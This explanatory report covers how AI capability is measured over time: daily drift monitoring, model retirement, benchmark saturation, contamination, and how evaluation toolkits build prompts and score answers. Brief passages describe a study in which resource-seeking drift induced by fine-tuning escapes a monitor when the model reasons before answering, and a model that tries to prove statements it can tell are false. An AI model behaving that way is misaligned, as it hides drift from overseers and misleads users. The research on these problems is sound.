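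These are matters of opinion with no answer key, so none of the three changes shows that a model became better or worse. They do show that an episode can be short. Someone who tested Opus 5 only once, during such an episode, could have published a result that no one could reproduce the following week.

### Measuring one model every day

Monitoring a model's capability requires asking it the same questions in the same way every day, starting soon after its release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an open-source project that has done this for Claude Opus 5.5 since September 24, 2026. ("Nerfing" is gamers' slang for making something weaker.) LiveNerf is run by one developer rather than an established testing body, but its logs are public and the post is unusually clear about what the project can't detect.

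LiveNerf started by screening 2,336 exam-style questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, asking the model each one four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt. For roughly 97% of the questions, its four answers were either all right or all wrong. LiveNerf dropped these and kept a panel of 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time.

When a model changes slightly, its accuracy changes much only on borderline questions. A small decline might lower the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 40% on a borderline question but only from 99.99% to 99.98% on an easy one, and no practical number of attempts would reveal the second drop. A decline can't show up at all on questions that the model always misses.

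Leaving the other questions in would waste almost the whole query budget, though it wouldn't make the results wrong. With the queries needed to ask all 2,336 questions once, a tester can ask the 78 borderline ones about 30 times. That reduces the standard error for those questions by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

Four attempts are a rough filter, though. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of answering correctly all four times, which would leave the question out of the panel.

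Each day, LiveNerf runs the 78 questions and 12 control questions through a fixed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the same prompts, grading and settings. The first ten days are the baseline, and later ten-day windows are compared with it:

| Window | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | Median output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 | 606 |
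| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 | 594 |

Both changes are smaller than the standard error of the change (1.8), so the project found no sign of a decline. The strength of this evidence depends on how large a decline had to be for the project to detect it.

At the usual 5% significance level, a measured change counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But if the true change were exactly that large, random noise would push the measurement below the line half the time. To get above the line 80% of the time, the true change has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

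smallest reliably detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.8 ≈ 5 points

LiveNerf committed in advance to a stricter 99% threshold, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58 and gives about 6.2 points, close to the project's own figure of about 6.6. A 3-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

Five points on this panel is only about four questions, less than 0.2% of the 2,336 that the project screened. A model could lose five points here and score almost the same on an ordinary benchmark.

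NinjaHawk also made some changes on purpose to see whether the panel would pick them up:

| Deliberate change | Accuracy (points) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

None of these drops in accuracy is significant even at the 5% level. The trials were noisier than the ten-day windows. With a standard error of 1.8 points, a true drop of 8.3 points would be hard to miss. But if the older model is 3.8 points worse on this panel, a full window would detect the swap at the 99% threshold only about a third of the time. So the accuracy scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic quietly served the older model.

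Output length is a better clue. It fell by at least 23% in all three trials, while the median in the daily runs stayed within about 3% of the baseline. A change in length is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model's ability has changed, since the provider might have made the model more concise.

Choosing borderline questions also tends to select faulty ones, because a good model will sometimes get a faulty question "wrong". When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the chosen questions, eight seemed to have the wrong answer in the key and about 30 were ambiguous. A model that improves will lose marks on a question with a wrong key. The project left the panel unchanged because replacing questions halfway through would have changed the test, but it provides a separate analysis of how much the faulty ones matter.

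The ten-day windows also make the monitor slow. If a model got worse for five days and then recovered, as in the Opus 5 episode, averaging over ten days would halve the measured drop. The actual drop would have to be about 10 points for the monitor to detect it reliably.

### Checking the monitor itself

A monitor can also give false alarms, and a null test measures how often. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so the true difference was zero. For questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. Ten such cases would have meant the error bars were too narrow. LiveNerf could run a similar check by comparing the odd and even days of its baseline.

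Kaplan also states how large a change could have gone undetected when the result is "no change". This bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval for the measured change. For LiveNerf's latest window, the interval runs from about −4.5 to +1.5 points, so any change on the panel was probably smaller than 4.5 points. This is more useful to a reader than "not significant", which could describe a very precise study or a very noisy one.

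The instrument measures disposition, such as whether a model tries to gain more resources than its task needs, not capability. Kaplan tried it on two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, by fine-tuning them on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. A monitor could miss such drift when the model can reason before answering. In that setting, a model fine-tuned on 75% harmful answers scored only 1.2 points lower on self-interest than one fine-tuned on correct answers, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower.

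The test with reasoning on was more precise: it could detect a change of about 3 points, compared with roughly 8 points for a similar comparison with reasoning off. But even a precise test will miss drift that doesn't appear in the setting the tester chose. LiveNerf runs Opus 5.5 at one effort setting, so its results might not show a change that affected only people using another setting.

### When the model is withdrawn

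Nobody can monitor a model after it has been retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects published research. They had a language model search the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026 for the names of models the researchers had used, then looked up the release and retirement dates of the 50 most common models. The resulting dataset has 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, with a paper that used three models counted as three mentions.

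In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the models were already retired at publication, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

The 42% figure is already too low. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no announced retirement date, so the 1,442 mentions of these models didn't count. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4o mini and two GPT-4o snapshots to shut down on January 14, 2027. If all of those mentions fell within the two-year limit, the share would rise to 58%. Some of the papers appeared more than two years before the shutdown date, but most of the mentions in the whole sample date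 from 2025 or later, so the true figure is probably above 50%. The count also leaves out papers that say only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to reproduce.

Two years is an arbitrary limit, and a paper doesn't become wrong when the model it tested is withdrawn. But if a newer model then gives a different result, readers can't tell whether the models differ or the original result was wrong.

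Providers currently promise little notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialized ones, including the "chat-latest" names. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and warns that dates can differ on cloud platforms. It doesn't expect to retire several of its current models before listed dates in 2027. Google Cloud offered one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash for exactly a year, from September 2024 to September 2025.

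Six months is short compared with the time academic publishing takes. In Iacono's audit, the newest model in a typical journal article was 395 days old when the article appeared. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 and shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 491 days. A journal article on GPT-5 with the same delay would appear about three months before the shutdown.

The app and the API can also follow different schedules. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged at the time. For almost a year, researchers could still test a model that ordinary ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

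Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as a reason to retire them, and names limits on research as one of the downsides. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a model, and hopes to make past models available again someday. Until then, outside researchers can't use them.

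### What researchers can save

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require exact version names, and they recommend open-weight models, with the weights archived next to the paper, where long-term reproducibility matters. Saving the model's answers is a third option, and it works for closed models too. The three protect against different losses:

| What the study keeps | What a reader can do after retirement | What the reader still can't do |
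|---|---|---|
| The dated model name | tell which build produced the result, and whether two studies used the same one | run that build |
| The prompts and the full answers | regrade the answers and look for mistakes in the original analysis | try a new question, prompt or setting |
| Open weights | run the same model on anything | reproduce the exact conditions, unless the study also kept the software and settings |

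Open weights preserve the most, but they don't guarantee identical results. Kaplan ran one unmodified open model on several rented servers and got results that differed by up to about 3 points. Researchers also can't always choose an open-weight model. A study of what ChatGPT tells patients has to use ChatGPT, and open-weight models account for only 12% of the model mentions in the biomedical papers.

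The 2023 dispute about GPT-4 shows why published answers and dated snapshots are useful. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published all their prompts and answers, so critics could see that the model had listed possible divisors of 19,997 without testing them. The dated snapshots let the critics test the same two versions on 500 new numbers. Since GPT-4's scheduled retirement date of October 23, 2026, only the saved answers remain. Anyone can still regrade them, but outsiders can no longer look for a prompt that would have made the June version write out its steps.

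## Tests that stop separating models, and how they are replaced

Even if every old model stayed available and unchanged, testers would still have to keep replacing their tests. Saturation leaves the best models bunched near the top score, and contamination lets a model score points from memory. Answer keys also go out of date when the world changes, and graders who use them then mark correct answers wrong.

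### Why 97% and 98% are a tie

Suppose two models take the invented 200-question chemistry test. One gets 194 questions right (97%) and the other 196 (98%). The standard error is about 1.2 points for the lower score and 1.0 for the higher one. If the scores are independent, the errors combine like this:

SE of the gap = √(1.21² + 0.99²) ≈ 1.6 points

The gap is 1 point, but it would have to be about 3 points (1.96 × 1.6) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The group would need about 1,900 questions for a 1-point gap to meet that standard.

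Comparing the models question by question usually gives a sharper answer, but it helps little here because they miss so few questions. In the clearest possible case, the weaker model misses the same four questions as the stronger one, plus two others. If the models were equally good, a 2–0 split in either direction would still happen half the time. Even a perfect model could beat the 98% model on only four questions, and a 4–0 split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. So a single run of this test could never show that a future model, however good, is better than the 98% model.

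Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and also score close to the highest level that looks achievable. If the models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Their index uses the five best scores:

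S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that gap

The saturation measure S is 1 when all five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a test. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, it uses the square root of that number, so a 200-question test counts as having about 14. On such a test, a best score of 93% and a fifth-best of 87% give an S of about 0.75, or "high" saturation, even though the ordinary formula puts that gap at two standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though their ranking barely changed.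 The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models that all scored about 30% would count as saturated. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, but the ranking of tests by saturation is fairly reliable.

Benchmarks over five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those from the past two years (54.5% versus 42.9%), but the age trend isn't statistically significant. The figure for recent benchmarks is perhaps more striking, and it fits the observation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

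Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others, though this is only suggestive because the groups differ in age. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but the study included only four private benchmarks, which are too few to show whether privacy helps. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Any benefit is likely to be limited, because privacy makes the answers harder to memorize but doesn't stop a model that has become good at the task from saturating the test.

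### Leaked answers and outdated answers

In the chemistry example, a model with leaked answers in its training data scored 85%. Suppose it would have scored 70% without them. If it has memorized a share m of the answers, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) × 0.70

and that equals 85% when m is 0.5. Memorizing half of the answer key is enough to add 15 points. A set of 200 new questions can reveal this. If the model drops back to 70% on those, the 15-point difference is more than three standard errors. The hard part is making sure that the new questions are no more difficult than the old ones.

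In practice, a test can have several faults at once. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Scores were inflated because they increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training. They were also held down, because many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions. A plateau on such a test is weak evidence of the models' limits.

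The third kind of wear affects tests of factual knowledge. A benchmark from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses a point. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five popular tests. They had a language model pick out the questions whose answers can change over time, ran automated web searches for the current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the keys. Multiplying their two percentages gives the outdated share of each whole test:

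| Test | Questions that are time-sensitive | Of those, outdated | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Some of these answers are probably not outdated, since the search step was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check. The BoolQ figure looks especially doubtful, because BoolQ consists of yes/no questions and even random guesses would disagree with the answer key only half the time. The percentages for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match, to two decimal places, the accuracy the paper gives for one of its tested models on the same questions. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

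Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer and was marked wrong for it. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA it was 23%, or about 4.5% of the whole test. A penalty of that size could easily reverse the order of two good models, though it wouldn't hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one. If 7% of the answer key is outdated, a perfectly informed model scores only about 93%, and the test can saturate at that score.

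All eight models came out in 2023 or 2024, and most are small. More up-to-date models tend to lose more points this way, so the problem may be larger now. The easiest fix is to put a date in the question ("As of May 2023, which country...").

### Reading the solutions instead of the scores

A saturated test still produces full transcripts of how each model solved each task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes estimating a model's ability from these transcripts. The researchers simulated saturation using past results, treating a question as saturated if the three best models from one half-year all solved it. They then tried to predict how the next half-year's models would do on the harder questions, using only correct solutions to the saturated ones.

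The best of four methods had another language model compare two transcripts and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The typical error therefore fell from about 1.2 units on the ability scale to 0.5. The baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next, but the other three methods, which scored transcripts singly or used features such as length, didn't clearly beat it.

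The gain was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the method did not beat the baseline in four of ten periods. It did worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the sample and the judges underestimated their mathematical ability by two to three units. This is a serious weakness, because testers most need a warning when a new kind of model is suddenly much more capable. Companies also often hide their models' reasoning, and removing it from the transcripts raised the error three- to fourfold in three of the four subjects. Even with reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline on coding tasks for all six closed models the researchers tried. It could be a useful stopgap while someone builds a harder test.

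### Newer questions, harder questions and retirement

The simplest defense against contamination is to use questions that are newer than the model's training data. Testers record when each question first appeared, look up when the model's training data ends, and score the model only on questions that appeared after that date. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are early examples. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, which regularly publish new ones.

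The end date of a model's training data has to come from the developer rather than the model, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave two different dates in Vasilyev's daily measurements. When two models have different end dates, a fair comparison uses only questions newer than both dates. Each question works for a limited time, because the next generation of models may have trained on it.

New questions can also be too easy from the start. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 97% on two high-school mathematics competitions from February of that year. Testers therefore need questions that are harder as well as new, and they usually get them by keeping only those that current models fail.

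MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, built its Apex problem set this way in August 2025. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the project gave difficult competition problems to four leading models and kept those that no model solved in four attempts. Late in the process 24 problems remained, but further checking showed that half were faulty, which left 12. Choosing problems that models fail also picks out faulty ones, as happened when LiveNerf looked for borderline questions. It also makes comparisons with the four models unfair, because the selection rule gave them a score of zero. By May 2026, the best score on Apex was 80%.

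Another approach is to drop the questions that all the leading models solve. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both would also solve the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap grows from 6 points to 11, but it comes from the same four or five questions either way. Dropping the easy questions saves money but adds no evidence about which model is better, unless the tester spends the savings on more hard questions or more attempts.

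Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, considers it harder to create meaningful tests for the best models than to raise scores on existing ones. That makes it tempting to keep an old test too long. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. A test dropped from a ranking can still be kept for other uses, since one that is too easy for the best models can still separate small ones.

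### MathArena as a test that keeps changing

All of these methods require someone to keep working on a test after its release. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT do this for MathArena, which they call an "evaluation platform" rather than a benchmark. By their definition, a platform's maintainers change its tasks as models saturate them, keep running it on new models, and post the results and the models' full answers on a public website.

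MathArena's set of research questions, ArXivMath, gets a new version every month. The process has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reads the abstracts of the previous month's mathematics papers and writes questions with a single checkable answer. This gives about 200 candidates.
2. The same model discards questions that make no sense without the paper, and adds any assumptions that the abstract left out.
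3. It also discards questions whose answer someone could guess from earlier work, papers that disclose the use of AI, and papers by people who haven't published in the field before.
4. A member of the team reviews what remains and removes anything doubtful. About 30 questions survive.
5. After the models have answered, the team checks the questions again, because the answers sometimes reveal an ambiguity that everyone had missed.

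This keeps the questions fresh, but there are only 30. At a score of 74%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 8 points, so two monthly versions could differ by 20 points without any change in the model. Pooling several months helps, though by then the oldest questions are less fresh. Gemini is also one of the models tested, which could bias the questions for or against it. MathArena has to switch off web search because the answers are in public papers, though working mathematicians would normally use it.

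In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best model on every benchmark in MathArena, with very uneven results:

| Task | Questions | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-school competitions with numerical answers | 63 | 97% on each |
| Proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 98% |
| Research questions from new papers | 103 | 74% |
| Refusing to "prove" false statements | 87 | 72% |
| Formal proofs of research results, checked by computer | 41 | 17% |

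The 2025 olympiad quickly went from nearly impossible for models to saturated. The best model released before it scored just under 5%.

The task with false statements partly measures propensity rather than capability. The prompt tells the model to try to prove the statement, and in one trial Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted doing so only about 14% of the time. When allowed to answer that a statement was false, it correctly rejected 61% of the false statements. So it could often recognize that a statement was false but tried to prove it anyway.

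The average score across MathArena's benchmarks rose from 45% for the best model of May 2025, o4-mini, to 84% for GPT-5.5 a year later. The olympiad results leave no doubt that progress was very fast, but the 39-point gain isn't a neutral measure of it. MathArena doesn't run every model on every benchmark, so it fills in missing results with item response theory. Several of the benchmarks didn't exist in May 2025, so part of the 45% is probably an estimate. The average also includes Apex, whose problems the researchers chose because the best models of August 2025 failed them, which pulls the older scores down.

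### Settings that make a model look worse than it is

A platform that tests many models with the same code risks treating some of them badly. Before publishing, the MathArena team therefore tries to reproduce the developer's own scores and looks for the cause of any difference. Dekoninck and colleagues list the problems they found, some of which had been live on the public leaderboard for a while:

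- A limit of 20 tool calls per problem was generous when they set it in September 2025. Some open models later kept running into it, and raising it to 200 doubled DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%.
- The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early.
- Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of tokens until the team switched on a setting that Anthropic's own code warned against using.
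- One company's servers cut off requests that stayed silent for several minutes, so its model failed on the problems that took longest.

The tool limit was the same for every model, but identical settings don't make a test fair if they keep one model from performing as well as it can. The limit also went out of date without being changed, because some newer models needed more calls. Rerunning the original code on a new model would have repeated the mistake.

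### How Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis keep up

MathArena covers one subject. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis try to follow general capability, and they handle change differently.

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines its own test runs with results from official leaderboards and other primary sources. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), it can often add a new model the day it is released, and it deliberately tests old and small models as well as the latest ones. When a test changes, Epoch AI keeps both versions. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used to calculate the ECI scores of 264 models, with separate entries for the old and new versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own mathematics test.

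Artificial Analysis also adds models quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis logged its first results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day that it published an article about the model. But its main product, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of a small set of tests, and the company keeps swapping them. Artificial Analysis documents these changes for 2026:

| Month | Removed | Added | Replaced by a newer version |
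|---|---|---|---|
| January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | |
| June | IFBench | | Terminal-Bench, τ-Bench, GDPval-AA |
| September | GPQA Diamond, τ-Bench | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench, AA-LCR |
| October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-Omniscience |

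The January version of the index had ten tests, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By the end of October, none of them remained in the index in its original form. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, lasted only five months. The October version draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. This should reduce contamination, but the study of 60 benchmarks provides no evidence that it will make the tests last longer.

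Financial ties are another issue, because Dekoninck and colleagues argue that the people who run a platform should have no stake in the results. The Bulgarian education ministry pays for part of MathArena. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI and collaborated on it. Google DeepMind's parent company sells models that Epoch AI ranks. The AI educator and investor Andrew Ng has a stake in Artificial Analysis, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI. These ties aren't evidence of bias, but they make it more important to publish logs and code so that outsiders can check the scores.

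### What happens to the trend line

Replacing tests keeps a ranking useful for choosing a model today, but makes it worse at showing progress. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with a score of 63. In October, its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, so a plot of top scores over time would wrongly suggest that AI was getting worse.

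The size of a point also changed. From the September version to the October version, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20, and the same gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 to 29. The models and settings were the same, so the new tests must have spread the scores further apart.

That complicates the most striking result of the October version, where the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model jumped from 3 points to 12. If each old point became 1.5 to 2 new points, as it did for those two models, the 3-point lead would have grown to between 4.5 and 6 points. The rest of the increase probably comes from new tests on which open-weight models do especially badly, so the wider lead doesn't mean that they fell behind in October.

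Scores can change even when the questions stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to newer language models for grading, and scores went up slightly. In November, it regraded every model's answers to the physics questions after the test's creators improved the grader.

To preserve a trend when a test is replaced, evaluators need to run some of the same models on both the old test and the new one and report the difference. Artificial Analysis did this when it cleaned up AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. Models scored 2 points lower on the new version on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Rerunning models on the whole Intelligence Index is much more expensive. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, stopped using the index in November 2026 because the new version covered only the newest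 models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

Globaia switched to the ECI, which uses overlapping results to put old and new tests on one scale. Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale, the Progress Index, together with its October tests. These scales provide a continuous record as tests change, but past scores can change too. Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points, and it may also revisit the two models that anchor the scale. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs to give the version number for the Intelligence Index, or the date they looked it up for the ECI.

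## How a shared evaluation toolkit works

Each new model or test requires running much the same program again. A research group that writes this program from scratch has to rewrite parts of it for every new test and provider. A shared toolkit supplies the common parts, so testers write only what is specific to their own test.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the chemistry group adds some multiple-choice questions and runs them through a toolkit. For one of them, Heron 2 receives this text:

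```
Which gas forms when zinc reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid?
A. Chlorine
B. Hydrogen
C. Oxygen
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

Nobody typed this prompt by hand. The toolkit built it from a task file. In lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval for short), a widely used toolkit from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, a task file is usually a few lines of configuration. A simplified one for this test might be:

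```
task: chemistry_mc
dataset: chemistry_questions
prompt: "{question} A. {a} B. {b} C. {c} D. {d} Answer:"
choices: [A, B, C, D]
correct: "{key}"
metric: accuracy
version: 1.0
```

The question then goes through these steps:

1. The toolkit reads the task file and loads the questions and the answer key.
2. The prompt template (the third line of the file) turns each question into text.
3. The toolkit puts the text into a request, which also specifies what should come back: written text, or the probabilities of certain answers.
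4. A model adapter converts the request into the format that Heron's API expects, sends it, and converts the reply back.
5. An extraction rule finds the answer in the reply. If Heron 2 writes "Answer: B", the rule returns "B".
6. The metric compares "B" with the key and gives one point.
7. After the last question, the toolkit averages the points and calculates a standard error.
8. A log stores the settings, and for every question the prompt, the full reply, the extracted answer and the points.

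Inspect, a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work a little differently. Its three main components are datasets, solvers and scorers. A solver covers everything between the question and the final answer, so it can be one call to the model or an entire scaffold.

For step 7, lm-eval uses bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random set of questions from the test, allowing repeated questions, and measures how much the average varies. Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, point out that this captures the uncertainty from the choice of questions rather than the variation between repeated runs.

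### What changes when a new model appears

When the developer releases Heron 3, the group reruns the command with the new model's name. The questions, template, extraction rule and metric stay the same. In Inspect, the command `inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna` tests one of OpenAI's models on a set of factual questions. To test a Claude model instead, UK AISI changes only the last part, to `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6`.

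A shared toolkit works because it keeps the adapter for each provider separate from the task file for each test. With 10 tests and 8 providers, it needs 10 task files and 8 adapters, whereas writing a separate script for each combination would require 80 scripts. Adding a ninth provider takes one new adapter instead of 10 new scripts.

The adapters need regular work because new models often come with new settings. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect added support for GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 alone. Another update that month fixed an error that could break agent tasks on Claude models that Inspect didn't yet recognize. But a developer has to make each change only once for every task to benefit.

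A shared toolkit saves labor, but testing a new model still means paying its provider for an answer to every question. Regrading avoids that charge, because Inspect can apply a new scorer to a saved log without contacting the model.

### Scoring by probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A toolkit can use these probabilities to grade a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. It adds each option to the end of the prompt and calculates the probability the model assigns to that option. The most likely option counts as the model's answer.

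For a prompt x and an option y made up of m tokens, the calculation is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token, given everything before it. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Since every probability is below 1, each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage.

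Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the toolkit compares the full text of two of the options:

| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.25, then 0.95 | −1.44 | −0.72 | −0.10 |

With the plain sum, the model's answer is "oxygen", which is wrong. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens changes the answer to "carbon dioxide", which is correct. Dividing by the number of bytes (roughly, letters) gives the same result here and doesn't depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens. lm-eval offers the byte-based version as a separate metric.

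Length normalization can also distort scores. After "carbon", the word "dioxide" is almost certain, so it raises the average without showing any knowledge of plants. A third method subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just for being common. Papers often don't specify the scoring method.

Single-letter options, as in the zinc question, avoid the length problem because all four are normally one token long. The toolkit can then read all four probabilities from a single call.

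Scoring by probability always produces an answer, so the toolkit never has to interpret the model's writing. It also works for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and may not write a usable answer. But it requires the probability of text that the tester supplies, which outsiders usually can't get for hosted models because many APIs return only the text that the model writes. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists OpenAI's chat API and Anthropic's API as unable to run this kind of task.

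Some hosted services return probabilities for the tokens the model writes. UK AISI lists OpenAI, Grok and TogetherAI among them, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. Those 20 might include the letters A to D. The alternatives rarely help when the answer options are full text, because if the model writes "oxygen", the service never calculates how likely "dioxide" would have been after "carbon".

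Reasoning models create another difficulty because they tend to do best when they can think before answering, but this method reads the probabilities immediately after the prompt. Since May 2026, lm-eval has blocked the use of thinking mode with probability scoring. According to Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the combination previously failed without warning the tester.

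### Scoring by reading the answer

For most hosted models, then, the toolkit has to let the model write a response and then find the answer in it. This is hard because there are many ways to write a correct answer. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem": the best automated tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the test is meant to measure.

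Suppose Heron 2 answers the zinc question with "The answer is B, hydrogen." A weaker model writes "The answer is D, carbon dioxide." The key says B. UK AISI's *Scorers* describes several rules that Inspect offers, and they disagree about these two replies:

| Scorer in Inspect | What it looks for | Heron 2 (correct) | Weaker model (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exact` | the whole reply is "B" | wrong | wrong |
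| `match`, default setting | the reply ends in "B" | wrong | wrong |
| `answer` | a letter after "ANSWER:" | wrong | wrong |
| `pattern`, set to find "answer is" and a letter | the letter is "B" | right | wrong |
| `includes`, default setting | a "b" anywhere, in upper or lower case | right | right |

Three of the five rules mark Heron 2's correct answer as wrong. The most lenient rule accepts it, but also accepts the wrong answer because "carbon" contains a "b". Only the fourth rule scores both answers correctly, but it would fail on a model that writes "I'd choose B".

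Each of these rules is sound. UK AISI intends `answer` for prompts that instruct the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and its choice, and `includes` works well when the target is a long, unusual word. Problems arise when the rule doesn't fit the prompt or the way the model usually formats its answers. If the prompt did specify "ANSWER: B" and Heron 2 didn't use that format, the score of zero is evidence about how well it follows instructions, not how well it knows chemistry. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examines such inconsistencies in multiple-choice testing.

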